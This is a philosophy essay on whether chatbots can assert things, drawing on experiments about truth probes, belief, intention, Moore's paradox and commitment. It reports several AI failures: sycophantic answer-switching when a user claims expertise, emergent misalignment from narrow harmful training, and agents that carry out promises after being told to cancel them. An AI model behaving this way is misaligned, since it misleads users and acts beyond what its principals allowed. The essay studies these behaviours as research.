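Some philosophers explain assertion without relying on what the speaker has in mind on a particular occasion. Williams and Bayne attribute to Peter Graham, and to Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, the view that assertions have the proper function of producing true beliefs in hearers. As with hearts, the function comes from past success. People keep making assertions, and listening to them, because hearers often end up with true beliefs.

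This view handles the difficult human cases well. A lie still counts as an assertion, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The toddler can assert that she went to the zoo, and the guide who answers without thinking can also make an assertion.

Chatbots also do fairly well. Williams and Bayne argue that they remain in use partly because their output is informative often enough, which would give their factual answers the right function, which is to inform. But if users and raters also reward flattery, some answers may have the function of pleasing the reader, and it could be hard to tell which ones from the text alone.

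A more serious problem is that a thermostat also has the function of informing people. One could accept that it asserts things, or say that function is only part of what makes speech assertion.

The second option seems better to me because of how assertion works among people. Marsili points out that people who say false things damage their reputations, and that this helps keep assertion useful for sharing information. People throw away a thermostat that is always wrong, but the thermostat has no reason to care. If assertion works partly because speakers have something to lose, a chatbot that reliably informs people may still lack something that human asserters have.

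## What experiments show about belief, intention and speech acts in language models

Experiments can help determine whether a language model has anything like beliefs, intentions or thoughts about a hearer, though whether assertion requires such states is a philosophical question. Most of these experiments concern belief. Researchers can record the numbers inside a network as it processes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", change some of them, and see how the output changes. They can also ask a model the same question in many ways and check whether its answers are consistent.

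### A direction for truth

If a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, the vectors it computes for the two groups should differ systematically. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a difference in LLaMA-2, an older family of models. They used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and recorded the vector at the end of each.

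Their simplest method takes the average vector for true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is the direction from the typical false statement to the typical true one. A probe can then classify a new statement as true or false by how far the statement's vector lies along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" with over 95% accuracy.

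True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth might only detect probable text. Negation helps to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, truth and probability were negatively correlated (r = −0.63). Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on data where the true statements were not the more probable ones.

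A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also intervened. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement, followed by "This statement is:". They then added θ to the vectors for false statements, or subtracted it from the vectors for true ones, and let the network finish. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

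(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 in the reverse test. However, a direction found from probable and improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. The experiment shows that the model's verdicts depend on states of this kind, but is weaker evidence that the states are specifically about truth.

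In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer network to show how a system trained to predict text could come to keep track of truth. In its training data, true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a network that registers that the first statement is false can predict the next one better. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that a model trained to predict tokens could have implicit beliefs only about tokens. This toy network is a counterexample to that general inference, though its learned state could also be described as tracking whether the text comes from a reliable source.

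### Four conditions for calling it a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. Readings of the state should mostly be correct on questions whose answers we expect the model to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested another team's probes, which were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

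That failure is a reason to require *coherence*. A model that counts "Madrid is in Spain" as true should count "Madrid is not in Spain" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change whether the model counts it as true. But many other properties of sentences are also coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners, so coherence alone doesn't show that the model believes a sentence.

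*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition mainly because it makes the readings useful to us. It is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself, because a person could have beliefs about both arithmetic and geography even if her brain stored them quite differently.

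The last requirement is *use*, which means the model must rely on the state in producing its output. For example, a person going out in the rain might ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Shifting the model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE" is only a narrow test of use.

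Later experiments give mixed results on how well current truth directions meet these conditions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four small models. In their main model, which has 32 layers, probes for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes classified almost all negated statements backwards, labelling true ones false and false ones true, so they were probably detecting an association between Paris and France. In the middle layers they handled negation correctly. Some of the earlier failures of coherence may therefore have come from probing the wrong layer.

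But Poulis and colleagues also tried harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." For these, probes were accurate only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to tasks that took several steps. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction. The evidence is best for simple facts such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain."

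Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, including fictional truths such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The probes may therefore detect whether a sentence is correct by the relevant standard, and not only whether it describes the world accurately.

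They then separated a general direction, which worked on every kind of data they tested, from directions that worked on only one kind. In a smaller model, they shifted activations along each direction and measured how strongly the model preferred right answers to wrong ones on about a thousand factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened the preference, while the general one slightly weakened it. Few shifts turned a wrong answer into a right one. So the direction that best met the uniformity condition did badly on the use condition. This suggests that several specialised states function as beliefs in a model, and that the general direction is a summary researchers can read but the model may not use.

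### When the output and the reading differ

If a chatbot believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, some belief-like state should stay the same when it outputs "Barcelona" for a geography quiz. Role-play can test this, because a model playing a historical character outputs things that contradict its ordinary answers.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They wrote false statements that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. They calibrated a truth probe so that its scores averaged 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. They also inserted the false claims into the model's replies, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and tested whether it would use the claims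 in further reasoning.

A prompt alone made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model identify as the character every time, but it hardly changed what the model internally represented as true. Three kinds of further training on the same model had the following results.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
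| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It teaches the model to prefer answers in character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. In *emergent misalignment*, training on narrow harmful material makes a model broadly malicious. The shift in the emergent misalignment row is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of claims, so the row is not strictly comparable with the others.

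On this evidence, a model prompted to play Darwin is rather like an actor. Its output changes, but the state that usually goes with its factual answers mostly doesn't. The separation isn't complete, because under a prompt the readings were still higher for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for ones he would have rejected.

Character training is harder to interpret because the model's behavior changed much more than its probe readings. The model defended the character's views more than four times as often as after simple training in character, but the probe readings moved only slightly. Someone who thinks that believing something means standing by it and reasoning from it could say that this model has largely acquired the character's beliefs, while someone who looks for an internal mark of truth would say that it mostly hasn't.

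Ying and colleagues studied another case in which a model departs from its ordinary answer. They asked a model science questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. They called it "sycophantic lying" when the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths could hardly detect these cases, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe trained on such cases scored above 0.95. Ordinary truth probes did somewhat better before fine-tuning, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.62 afterwards.

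The model therefore has an internal state that differs when it gives in to the user, but it is not the state that distinguishes ordinary truths from falsehoods. It is less clear that the model is lying. A student who changes her answer because a mathematician disagrees may simply have changed her mind. If the model did something similar, we would expect a truth probe to miss it, because the model's internal state would not conflict with its output.

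### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Some philosophers hold an interpretationist view, on which a system believes something if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. This view doesn't require an internal mark of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that the behaviour of language models could reveal stable beliefs, partly because a model can't collect its winnings from a bet.

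Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried the behavioural approach anyway. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a probability, a multiple-choice estimate and various decisions.

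Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a patient having the disease. Smolin and Wilder might tell it to order a test if the probability is above one third. They might instead offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, which is worth 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. Or they might say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, in which case the expected loss is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 without the test and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 with it. A model that acts on its 40% estimate should order the test in the first and third versions and take the bet in the second.

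They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). In words, the higher the degree of belief, the likelier a "yes". They inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. They remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one didn't improve them.

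Weaker models were less consistent. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, often answered yes only at a higher probability when the question was about a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The experiment also bears on whether models can report their own states. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked accounted for over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. So if such a model outputs "I'm about 40% sure", we can usually predict from this what it will do. This doesn't show that the model introspects. A guide who is asked how likely it is to rain looks at the sky, not at her own mind, and her answer still predicts whether she will take an umbrella.

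Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that models believe anything. They also tested single decisions, not long conversations. But for capable models, one underlying estimate explains responses to requests that look quite different. This makes it harder to argue that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it merely produces different sentences for different requests.

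### A state that sets the task

There is less evidence about intention. Scott and colleagues tested only what happens after an ambiguous word is in the text, but older research examined the state that comes before a word and helps produce it.

Suppose a prompt reads "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, Spain:". A model will probably continue with "Madrid", although nobody has told it to name capitals. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the state that represents this task. They studied *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The researchers first averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts that demonstrated the task. Then they ran prompts with the answers scrambled, so that no task was apparent, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much more likely the right answer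 became. They added up the average outputs of the most influential heads to get a single *function vector* for the task. Ten heads were enough for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

Adding this vector to the network's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector for capitals added, it continued with Amsterdam.

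The vector appears to do more than make the names of capitals more probable. "Madrid" is among the top five words it favours when read directly as a prediction, but when Todd and colleagues replaced it with a new vector that favoured the same top hundred words, accuracy on capitals fell from 83% to 58%. A similar substitute for the vector that produces opposites hardly worked at all. They also combined the vectors for repeating the first item in a list, repeating the last, and giving the capital of the first into one for giving the capital of the last. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples to learn from.

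A function vector for capitals is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for when they describe implicit intentions as connections between internal representations and output. It exists before the word "Madrid", specifies what sort of word is to come, and helps to cause it. But a thermostat's dial also sets what the device will do, so these features may not be enough for an intention. Someone can also intend to name a capital without intending to tell anyone what it is, as a pupil does when filling in a worksheet. The function vector doesn't show whether the model is more like the pupil or the guide.

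These tasks also have very short answers, whereas people often settle what they want to say well before they say it. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so Smolin and Wilder could test whether that reasoning has a lasting influence. For each case, they had two models produce five chains of reasoning, then sampled several answers from each chain. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which chain came before. Decisions were also easier to predict from other answers that followed the same chain. A model's early reasoning thus shapes what it does later, as one would expect if it makes up its mind. This still falls short of an intention to inform, since a model can make up its mind about a patient without meaning to tell anybody.

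### Moore's paradox

The best experimental evidence on assertion itself concerns Moore's paradox. It is odd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this paradox to test whether models take the speech act into account when they judge what somebody says.

The experiment tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. It used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", each in three sentences. One continued with "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), one with "but that's okay" (the harmless sentence), and one with "but it isn't" (the contradiction). The models had to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement and answer whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence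 most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them.

A model might have learned only that sentences of this form are bad. To test this, Zheng and colleagues first reworded the sentences, for example by inserting "the back gate is closed" between the two halves. No family of models accepted the reworded sentences more often than the originals. The researchers then kept the original wording but changed the situation. In the new situation, a teacher asks each pupil to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

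This makes sense, because Robin is reading the first half rather than asserting it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 points when they didn't. Two controls tested how much of this increase came from the classroom story itself. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half isn't on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the effect depended on whether Robin was reading or asserting, though the story probably explains part of the increase without reasoning.

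The next question is how the models arrive at these judgements. A hearer who understands assertion could infer Robin's situation from her willingness to say such a thing. Zheng and colleagues set out four possible situations.

| | The gate | Robin's evidence | Her belief | What she does | Is the sentence true? | Does it make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | it looked closed | closed | asserts | no | no |
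| 2 | closed | none | no view | asserts | yes | no |
| 3 | closed | it looked closed | not closed, because of a feeling | asserts | yes | yes |
| 4 | not closed | it didn't look closed | not closed | reads aloud | no | yes |

A hearer who considers only whether the sentence is true will get situations 2 and 4 wrong. To do better, the hearer must think about how a speaker chooses her words. Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of this called the Rational Speech Act framework. Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or Moore's sentence. She prefers words that narrow down the possibilities. If all four situations are equally likely, the probability that she says *u* in situation *s* is proportional to

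A(*s*, *u*) / n(*u*)

where n(*u*) is the number of situations in which *u* is true, and A(*s*, *u*) is 1 if she may say *u* in that situation and 0 if she may not. The hearer then works backwards from what she said to the situations in which she would have said it.

Suppose first that Robin may say anything true. In situation 2, "The side gate is closed" gets a weight of 1/3, because it is true in three situations. "I don't know" and Moore's sentence get 1/2 each. Dividing each weight by the total gives Moore's sentence a probability of 0.375, even though this is the classic absurd case. In situation 4 she never says the sentence, because it is false.

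Under two further rules, someone who reads aloud may say what is on the page whether or not it is true, and someone who asserts may say only what her evidence justifies. The second rule excludes Moore's sentence in situation 2, where Robin has no evidence about the gate. In situation 4, she may now say that the gate is closed (weight 1/3) or say Moore's sentence (weight 1/2), which gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A hearer who reasons about this speaker will correctly consider only situations 3 and 4.

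If the rule were instead "assert only what you believe", Robin could not say Moore's sentence in situation 3. She could say only that the gate isn't closed, even though her evidence suggests it is. Zheng and colleagues asked the models how likely Robin was to say each thing in twelve situations, including these four and others such as teasing a friend. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the belief rule. When the K2 models reasoned first, their answers fitted both rules equally well.

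They then asked the models the reverse question, which situations Robin was likely to be in if she said Moore's sentence. A consistent hearer would exclude every situation in which it thought she wouldn't say it, but most models didn't. Many denied that Robin would say the sentence in situation 3, and then chose situation 3 as one she was likely to be in if she said it. Depending on the family of models, such errors occurred in 2% to 34% of the relevant situations without reasoning, and in 27% to 58% with reasoning.

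Zheng and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. When the models had no further context, 70% of the chains of reasoning stated a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. The Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their chains. No chain went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

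A philosophy student might also recall a rule, so doing so isn't in itself a sign of misunderstanding. The inconsistency between the two sets of answers is better evidence that the models' understanding is incomplete. It would help to know how consistently people answer the same questions, because few of us have a settled view about what Robin would say if a feeling contradicted what she saw. Larger models may also do better than these twelve.

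### Judging assertions and making them

Tiehen objected to chatbot assertion on the grounds that a speaker must have intentions about the hearer's mind. Most tests of theory of mind consist of questions about a character in a story, such as where Sally will look for her marble. GPT-4 succeeded with nested beliefs, but Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that models failed when he trivially altered the standard tests, and in 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues concluded that models could not reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. Zheng and colleagues, who cite the Ullman and Suzgun studies as background, tested twelve models, all newer than the ones that produced these results.

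The newer experiments suggest that capable models can draw stable conclusions about people but don't always use them. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models gave consistent answers about who the werewolf was, which they had to infer from what the players said and did. Consistent answers need not be correct, though, and a hidden role is not quite a mental state. When Zheng and colleagues asked models what led a speaker named Robin to say what she did, most models failed to apply their own view of how she chooses her words.

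All of these tests measure how well a model judges other people, and none puts the model in the speaker's position. Even what Zheng and colleagues call a model's "speaker" consists of its ratings of what Robin would say. Judging well isn't enough for making assertions, because someone can judge what others say without asserting anything. It isn't necessary either, since the toddler who says "zoo!" would fail all of these tests but still seems to be telling her father something.

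The experiment on sycophancy comes closer to testing how a model responds to its own hearer, because the model's answer changes with what the user claims to believe. A speaker with Grice's communicative intention also considers what the hearer believes, but in order to change it. The sycophantic model changes its answer to match the user's belief, which is nearly the opposite of informing somebody.

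To learn whether a model itself follows the belief rule, researchers would have to compare its factual statements with its belief-like states. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the two usually agree in capable models when they are asked for an estimate. But agreement alone doesn't show that a model is following a rule, since a thermostat's display also agrees with its sensor. A model can recall the rule that asserters must believe what they say, and apply it to Robin, without the rule affecting its own outputs.

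## Whether a machine can be bound by the norms of assertion

Many philosophers think an utterance is an assertion partly because certain rules apply to it, whether or not the speaker obeys them. A rule can apply to someone who breaks it, as it does to a guide who lies to a tourist. Someone can also do what a rule requires without following it. For example, a person who has never heard of Lent may happen to eat no meat for forty days without keeping the fast. If these philosophers are right, we can't tell whether a chatbot has asserted that Madrid is the capital of Spain by checking how accurate it is. We need to know what makes such rules apply to a speaker.

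### Rules that define an act

Some rules regulate an activity that would exist without them. People drove cars before there were speed limits. Other rules are *constitutive*, which means they help to make the activity what it is. Without the rules of chess, people could still push carved figures around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that assertion has a constitutive rule, the knowledge rule:

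One must: assert *p* only if one knows *p*.

Cappelen and Dever list several rivals to the knowledge rule, which require that *p* be true, that the speaker have warrant for *p* (good enough grounds), or that she rationally believe that she knows *p*. Suppose a guide tells a tourist that a museum is open because its website said so an hour ago, but a burst pipe has just closed it. She has followed the warrant rule but broken the truth and knowledge rules. If she had guessed and the museum had been open, she would have followed the truth rule but broken the other two.

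On this view, different rules also explain how the same words can be used for different acts, such as asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. Zheng and colleagues gave reading aloud its own rule in their model of Robin. They point out that guessing and promising commit a speaker in other ways, so each would need a rule too.

Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison of assertion with chess. Nobody can play chess unless its rules are in force, and on this view nobody can assert anything unless the norm of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who moves a bishop like a rook hasn't made a chess move, whereas someone who lies has made an assertion. Lying is more like committing a foul in football, since a player who commits a foul is still playing. The norm of assertion can therefore be in force even when a speaker breaks it.

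According to one proposal, the norm binds speakers who understand it or intentionally commit to it. Few people could state the knowledge rule, and philosophers still argue over whether it is the right one, so the understanding would have to be implicit. Williams and Bayne think chatbots may have this implicit understanding, because their behaviour largely fits the norms of assertion and their algorithms plausibly encode those norms. But a model trained on text by people who mostly follow a rule could reproduce the pattern without being bound by the rule. Cappelen and Dever raise the more basic question of what it is to follow a norm, and whether a machine can do so.

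### Commitments and the people who keep score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom places the rules of assertion in a social setting he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), players keep score of one another's *commitments* (what each has undertaken to stand by) and *entitlements* (the commitments each has a right to).

When the guide says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the tourist adds this to the guide's score, along with what follows from it, such as that Barcelona is not the capital. If the guide has good reasons for the claim, she is entitled to it, and the tourist may use it too. He can tell his wife that Madrid is the capital and refer her to the guide if she asks how he knows. In slides for a talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) calls this "epistemic buck-passing", a term borrowed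 from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. An asserter thus licenses others to rely on the claim and agrees to answer for it if they do.

The licence an assertion gives others to reason from it can do harm when the speaker claims more than her reasons support. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to overclaiming by language models. A reader who draws further conclusions from an overstated result will pass its defect on to people who never saw the original. The speaker will never have to answer for most of those conclusions.

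Brandom holds that commitment is a social status, which a community creates by treating its members as committed. This might suggest that a chatbot is committed to its answers if enough users treat it that way, just as a banknote is money because people treat it as money. *Asymmetric Communication* rejects this inference. It accepts that a machine's output can cause people to keep track of commitments, but argues that commitment belongs to a practice in which the participants assess one another, and that language models don't take part in the assessing.

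This claim is too strong as a description of behaviour. A chatbot can point out that a user's latest claim contradicts an earlier one, or ask for a reason. Williams and Bayne note that advanced chatbots also defend, explain and retract their own statements to an impressive degree. A better objection is that the score makes no difference to the chatbot, just as a chess program can keep track of which side is ahead without minding if it loses.

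### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, turn this objection into an argument that an entity can assert only if it meets two requirements. It must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

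Base models don't meet the first of these requirements, because their sentences have only the function of being probable. Fine-tuning for correctness or "groundedness" may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. In Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), groundedness meant that an early chatbot avoided factual statements that outside sources didn't support. Its developers measured how well it did this and fine-tuned it to consult such sources.

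Butlin and Viebahn think that even these fine-tuned models can't be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, a speaker is sanctionable only if it meets three conditions, which can be called tracking, sensitivity and interest:

- *Tracking:* the agents it interacts with keep track of its credibility.
- *Sensitivity:* it is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- *Interest:* losing credibility is bad for it.

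A guide who keeps sending tourists to the wrong museum meets all three conditions. Tourists warn one another about her, she notices that fewer people ask her anything, and she has reason to mind. Chatbots meet the tracking condition, since users can learn how accurate and consistent a particular chatbot is. Some may also meet the sensitivity condition, because human raters' judgements during fine-tuning shape a model's later answers.

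To show that tracking and sensitivity aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The users are keeping track of its credibility and the device responds, but it is implausible that it asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it. On their view, it lacks interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They don't give a full account of interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its environment. They see little reason to think that current chatbots do either. (They allow that people can use AI systems to produce assertions on their own behalf.)

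### Whether the speaker must have something to lose

The thermometer example supports the interest condition less than it first appears to. Williams and Bayne point out that, besides lacking interests, a thermometer can't defend or explain its readings, can't switch from informing people to joking or asking questions, and has no states that resemble beliefs. They think that if it had these features, we would be less sure that it was not even on the way to asserting things. The example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of lacking interests, which would require a system with no interests but all of an asserter's other abilities. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, an advanced chatbot is close to being such a system, but whether it asserts anything is the question in dispute.

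The condition also can't require that losing credibility be bad for the speaker on every occasion, because some human assertions would fail it. Suppose a witness hopes the police will decide he is unreliable and stop calling him in. He wants to lose credibility, but when he tells them he saw a red car, he still asserts it. At most, the condition can require that the speaker be the kind of being for which losing credibility is normally bad.

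Young children also test the interest condition. Losing credibility seems bad for them, although Williams and Bayne say that there is no robust sense in which it is. If they were right, the condition would imply that a toddler who reports that she went to the zoo isn't asserting it. But a child whom nobody believes when she says that her ear hurts is worse off for it, even if she has no idea what a reputation is. Having something to lose is much less demanding than understanding that one has it, so the interest condition handles young children better than a requirement of self-awareness would.

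One reason why assertion should require a stake, according to the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, is that we want people who publicly assert something to stake some of their reputation on it. This gives speakers a reason to be careful and hearers a reason to expect care. But training can also make a system careful, without a stake. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that such training is repair, like recalibrating a faulty thermometer, rather than sanction, like blaming a careless guide. Their reply is persuasive if holding people to account is part of what assertion is. Someone who thinks assertion exists only to spread reliable information will see less reason to care how a speaker became reliable.

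Butlin and Viebahn's paper was finished by 2024, and some newer systems have more to lose than the chatbots they had in mind. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* describes "stateful" agents on social media that make plans and remember people by taking notes. Their memory is fallible, and one posted a joke about existing through documentation and then forgetting to document things.

An agent with a lasting account and memory meets the tracking and sensitivity conditions more fully than an ordinary chatbot. The account's history gives readers something definite to trust or distrust. If a reader catches a mistake, the agent can record it and check similar claims in future, so it can respond to the people who rely on it. A chatbot without lasting memory responds mostly to raters rather than to its users.

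The interest condition is harder to judge. An agent might spend months selling walking tours of Madrid from its own account, then lose customers after posting several false claims about the city. The loss of credibility frustrates the agent's goal, and having a goal might be a way of caring about its environment. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that such caring could be enough without consciousness. Yet if the operator can replace the goal by editing a line of instructions, the lost sales seem bad only for the operator. Better evidence would come from an agent that protected its credibility without being told to, even when this hindered its other aims, and kept doing so when its task changed. Having memory and an account isn't enough to show that an agent would do this.

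It may also be unclear who or what has lost the credibility. Schlangen writes that a human being exists once and can't be recovered after death, while a chatbot can be backed up and restored, and that it is easy to confuse the general model with a particular running copy. Naming a model and retraining or abandoning it after bad replies creates some accountability, but only "in aggregate". The copy that misinformed the tourist may have stopped running long before anyone complained. An agent with its own notes and account is easier to single out, though an operator could still copy the notes to a new account with a clean reputation.

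### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton treats a speaker's relation to its own claims as decisive, and distinguishes *norm-sensitivity* from *norm-responsibility*. A norm-sensitive system produces output that fits the norms and adjusts it when somebody objects. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, and treats its claims as its own commitments, for which others may hold it to account. Leighton regards this as a difference in kind, and thinks language models are highly norm-sensitive but entirely lack norm-responsibility.

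In one of Leighton's examples, a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The chatbot apologises and agrees. The correction is now part of the text it is continuing, which makes replies consistent with the correction more probable. But in a new conversation the chatbot may make the same mistake, so Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything.

Leighton argues that the model doesn't recognise its outputs as its own commitments and, when it apologises, doesn't grasp that it was committed to something false. It can supply reasons without understanding how they help defend a claim. It also can't bear the consequences of being wrong, so responsibility falls on the developers, the companies that deploy the model, and the users who rely on it. Leighton therefore calls the outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they work as claims in a conversation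 but any commitments belong to people.

Leighton's view is the same for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, with no pressure to reconcile the two. The view also holds for systems with lasting memory, because a system can retrieve an old statement without treating it as a commitment that it must defend or withdraw.

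The point about starting again is weaker than it looks. A man with severe amnesia might tell a tourist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, accept a correction, and say the same thing to someone else the next day. He is a bad source, but he seems to assert something each time. Forgetting a commitment affects whether a speaker can keep it, but it is less obvious that forgetting affects whether he made it.

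Recent experiments also test how far a written record can make earlier outputs constrain later ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put agents in a simulated office chat. In a typical case, the agent promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to. Only Alice, or someone she or the operator has authorised, can release the agent from the promise.

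When the person it had made a promise to cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still carried out the promised action in 69% of runs. In transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation and then acts anyway a few turns later. Two larger models almost never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority told them to, unless the operator had given them a policy about who could cancel. Wei and colleagues then had the agents keep a ledger of their commitments. In four of the five models they tried this with, the agents stopped acting on promises they had been released from. One of them, gpt-6-luna, handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

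These are promises, not assertions, but both create commitments, and the ledger does some of what Leighton found lacking. Leighton sometimes describes the missing element as a stable mechanism for keeping and regulating commitments. Engineers can build that, and have partly done so. Elsewhere Leighton describes it as a self-conscious relation to one's own speech, and would presumably regard the ledger as just more text for the model to continue. On that description, no improvement in record-keeping could be enough, and the argument depends on whether machines can be self-aware. Leighton says the analysis concerns current systems, but also that better training will not close the gap. The examples of forgetting and inconsistency are not enough to support the claim about training.

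### The argument from personhood

Schlangen offers a short argument that chatbots can't assert:

1. Assertion requires personhood.
2. Language models are not persons.
3. So language models do not assert.

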